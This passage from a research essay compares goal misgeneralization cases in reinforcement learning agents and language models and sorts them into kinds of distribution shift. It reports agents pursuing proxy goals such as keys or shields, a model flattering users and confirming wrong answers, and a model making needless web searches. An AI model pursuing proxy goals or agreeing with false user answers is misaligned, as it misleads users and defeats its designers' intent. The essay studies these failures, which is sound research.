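Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this choice with more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. The original agent may therefore sometimes have gone to the gem because the gem was the only object it could see. They redrew the objects to remove this difference and used small mazes without dead ends, where the agent never has to cross one object to reach the other.

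They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Trained agents normally took about 4 steps to reach an object and an agent moving at random took 96, so the episode length showed whether an agent was still competent. Most agents stayed competent when the line was red or green, but some did not when it was blue.

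Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this to how screens encode colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that uses the green channel will also respond to a green line, but may not detect a red one. On plain black backgrounds, the strength of agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line.

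All 100 agents faced the same kind of shift, from the same level generator to the same 1,000 test levels, but they made different choices. The category of shift can't explain these differences, and a single training run would not have revealed them. Rarer behaviour is even easier to miss. For example, only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

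### A proxy that only partly fits the reward

In Langosco and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Its average return was much lower than in training.

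If X is the screen and Y is the best object to go to next, this is covariate shift, because the rules have not changed. The test states also lie entirely outside the training support. In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, the numbers of unused keys and closed chests go from 3 and 6 to 2 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 0 and 3 as the agent opens chests, so chests always outnumber keys. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, keys always outnumber chests.

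Now let X be picking up a key and Y be whether that key ever opens a chest. For an agent that opens as many chests as it can, P(Y|X) falls from 1 to 0.5, which is concept shift.

Neither description covers how well the proxy fitted the training reward. In CoinRun, always moving right earned the full reward. In Keys and Chests, an agent that only collected keys would earn nothing, so it had to learn to open chests too. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because collecting them gives more frequent feedback. But in training, an agent that uses all its keys opens one chest per key, so it can't collect keys much more often than it earns rewards, though it does collect them earlier.

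The failure is also a matter of degree. The training algorithm discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 100-step detour to collect spare keys reduces the next chest's discounted value by about 10%. The agent loses the whole reward only if it never returns to the chest.

For a partial failure like this, a low return is weak evidence about the agent's goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore also scores its agents under the proxy reward function, which was never used for training. An agent that scores well on the proxy but earns little of the intended reward is using its skills to pursue the proxy.

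### Shifts that the agent causes

In an agent-induced shift, the agent's own actions change the distribution of situations it meets. Shah and colleagues give two examples, both in small grid worlds.

Monster Gridworld has 14 × 14 squares and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield instead. The best strategy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples when there are none.

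Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields are nearly always useful. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random once the monsters were gone.

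The category depends on which populations one compares. If one compares starting grids, there is no shift, because training and test episodes begin in the same way. If one compares individual time steps, the distribution changes, because grids without monsters are much more common at test time. Let X be the grid, the number of shields held and the agent's action, and let Y be the reward for that step. The change is then covariate shift, because the game's rules, and therefore the distribution of Y given X, stay the same.

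The best action is a poor choice of Y here because it depends on how much time is left. On the last step, an apple in the next square is worth more than a shield, but the shield may be worth more with 175 steps to go and several monsters nearby. If Y were the best action, lengthening the episode could change P(Y|X) without any change to the grid.

Grids without monsters are rare but possible in training, so importance weights may exist. But they would depend on the agent. An agent that never picks up a shield never destroys a monster, so it would not cause this shift. A designer therefore can't collect the deployment data before running the agent, and retraining the agent changes the data again. Longer training episodes avoid the problem by letting the agent cause the shift during training. Starting some training episodes without monsters might also work.

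Training contained information about the right goal, since the agents earned points for apples and never for shields. The agents did not ignore this information completely, as Shah and colleagues place their behaviour between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there are monsters. We cannot predict where in that range an agent will end up just by classifying the shift as covariate.

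Tree Gridworld removes the division between training and testing. The agent gets 1 point for each tree it chops down, the environment never resets, and the agent never stops learning. There are at most 10 trees. When n trees are standing, the probability that a new one appears in a given step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance that a tree regrows is 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none, so the agent should chop slowly enough to keep some trees standing.

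At first, the agent was too clumsy to do much damage. As it improved, its reward rose, but then it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when more than six trees were left.

The agent could recover partly because Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the environment at once. If every copy were bare, a new tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps on average, compared with every million steps in a single copy. When they set the minimum probability to zero, the trees never came back.

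Classifying the failure requires picking a moment and treating everything before it as training data. Shah and colleagues pick the initial peak in reward, just before the collapse. If X is the grid and the action, and Y is the immediate reward, the failure is covariate shift, because a felled tree is always worth 1 point. If X is only the act of felling a tree, and Y is whether a new tree grows in the next 10 steps, it is concept shift. The probability of new growth is about 97% if nine trees remain and the agent leaves them alone, but 0.001% if it has just felled the last one. If the chosen moment comes after the recovery, the training data include bare grids and there may be no failure left to classify.

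Whether this is goal misgeneralization is debatable, because the agent may not have known what happens when the trees run out. Shah and colleagues list chopping at a given speed among its capabilities, so it may have been able to slow down. But it took a long time to learn to do so, and it might not pass their test for capability, which is whether an agent can be quickly tuned to perform the task.

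### A shift that the agent cannot see at first

The cultural transmission experiment uses the same agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down. The agent must visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting an incorrect one. In training, a partner that knows the order is sometimes present and may disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

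In testing, Shah and colleagues replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to an incorrect sphere. The agent followed it, losing more and more reward. Over 100 test episodes, the agent did far worse than a random policy, which usually gets a total reward of 0 or 1, as does doing nothing. The agent could see its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the anti-expert.

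Let X be everything the agent has observed in the episode, and let Y be the correct next sphere. In CoinRun, the full screen shows where the coin is, but here, if the two partners look alike, nothing distinguishes them before the first penalty. Given the same observations, the probability that the partner is going to the correct sphere is 1 in training and 0 at test. This is concept shift even though X includes everything the agent can observe.

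After the first penalty, the agent's observations are outside the training support, because following the partner never led to a penalty in training. But they are enough to show that the partner is unreliable, so an ideal agent would follow the anti-expert until the first penalty and then explore on its own.

Concept shift therefore explains the first mistake, which even the ideal agent would make, but not why the agent kept following. The usual remedy for concept shift is to collect labels in deployment, but this agent was already receiving them as rewards and did not act on them. The agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners, which would give it practice at deciding whom to follow.

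A similar experiment with a language model lacks this initial uncertainty. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B Instruct on greatest common divisor problems in which a user proposes an answer. The user was always right in training, and the model learned to praise the user and confirm the answer. In testing, the user was wrong, and the model often agreed anyway. If X is the whole prompt and Y is whether the user's answer is correct, this is covariate shift, because the model can check the arithmetic before it replies.

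Wichers and colleagues reduced the problem by adding an instruction to the training prompts, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct", and leaving it out in testing. This made the training prompts less like the test prompts, yet the model agreed with fewer wrong answers. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

Correction without labels may make things worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used the same kind of problem with larger models, then trained them to give consistent outputs without telling them which answers were right. Each of the seven methods they tried increased agreement with wrong answers more often than it reduced it.

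### Language models with two possible rules

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without changing its weights. Its prompt contained ten example dialogues. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. The test expressions had zero to three unknowns, with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

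Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but it generated redundant questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, for example, it generated a question about the value of 6 before giving the answer, 8. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. This was not a capability failure, because Gopher could still do the arithmetic.

If the ten examples are the training data, at least three choices of X are reasonable. Y is the right kind of reply, either a question or an answer.

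| Input X | Category when there are no unknowns | Do the examples cover the test? |
|---|---|---|
| The expression and the dialogue so far | Covariate shift | No |
| Whether this is the first reply | Concept shift | Yes |
| How many values are still missing | Covariate and label shift | Yes |

The last row is the most surprising because, described this way, the test contains nothing new. By the end of every example, no values are missing and the right reply is an answer. The support also depends on what counts as training. Gopher's original training text almost certainly included simple sums, even though the ten examples did not.

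If X is the whole dialogue, expressions with one or three unknowns are also covariate shift outside the examples' support, but Gopher handled them correctly. The difference from expressions with no unknowns is that "always ask at least one question" and "ask only for missing values" lead to the same behaviour whenever at least one value is missing.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, provide a more recent case in which both distributions are known. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions and 500 maths questions. In each run, they added a cue, such as a label resembling a web-index entry, to every factual question but to none of the maths questions. They then tested the model on maths questions with and without the cue.

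On GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems, the model trained with the web-index label searched the web in 40.1% of problems with the label and 0.9% of those without it. A model trained without cues showed a gap of 1.4 percentage points. This is covariate shift if X is the whole question and Y is the tool the question needs, because the cue doesn't affect which tool is useful, but it is concept shift if X is only the cue.

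Several results vary while these categories stay the same:

- When Yang and colleagues put code-like cues on the maths questions instead, the model did not learn a comparable habit of using Python on factual questions. They suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the model learns to use the tool well. In their runs, the model improved at factual questions but not at maths.
- Code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the cue's meaning also matters.
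- With another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, 80% of the cued training questions needed search in one run, and the model still made 11.7 percentage points more searches on a harder maths set. At 70%, the effect disappeared. In CoinRun, by contrast, randomizing only 2% of the levels helped a great deal.

Yang and colleagues trained only once in each condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The case is also a borderline example of goal misgeneralization. Their reward depended only on the final answer, and the web-index label barely affected the model's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without. Needless searches therefore barely reduced the model's reward. When the researchers added a penalty for unnecessary tool calls, the label's effect on searches fell to 0.3 percentage points or less, which suggests that the original reward was partly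 responsible for the needless searches.

### Comparing the cases

The table uses the broadest X discussed for each case.

| Case | X | Y | Category | Does the training support cover the test? | Who caused the shift? | Was competence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | Screen | Location of the right object | Covariate, if the designer has decided what is right | No | Experimenters | Yes |
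| Keys and Chests | Screen | Best object to go to next | Covariate | No | Experimenters | Yes, in collecting keys |
| Monster Gridworld | Grid, shields held and action | Immediate reward | Covariate | Thinly | The agent, once episodes were longer | Yes |
| Tree Gridworld | Grid and action | Immediate reward | Covariate | Depends on the moment chosen | The agent | Yes for chopping, doubtful for restraint |
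| Cultural transmission | Episode so far | Correct next sphere | Concept, until the first penalty | Only until the first penalty | Experimenters | Yes, in following the partner |
| Linear expressions | Expression and dialogue | Question or answer | Covariate | No, if the examples are the training data | Experimenters | Yes |
| Web search on maths questions | Question and cue | Tool needed | Covariate | No | Experimenters | Yes, though the reward barely fell |

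The categories do separate cultural transmission from the other cases in one important way. In cultural transmission, no rule based on the agent's observations could avoid the first mistake and still follow the expert in training. In the other cases, once the designer has decided what is right, the observations contain enough information for the agent to do it. Any of these cases can become concept shift if X includes only the information the agent uses, but that classification doesn't show whether the full observations were sufficient.

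The categories miss most of the differences between covariate shifts that matter for a remedy. In the maze, the designer has to decide whether the agent should pursue lines or yellow objects before anyone can correct it. The designer of Monster Gridworld already knows the intended goal, but needs training episodes long enough for the agent to destroy the monsters. In Tree Gridworld, more experience eventually corrected the agent, but only because the trees could grow back.
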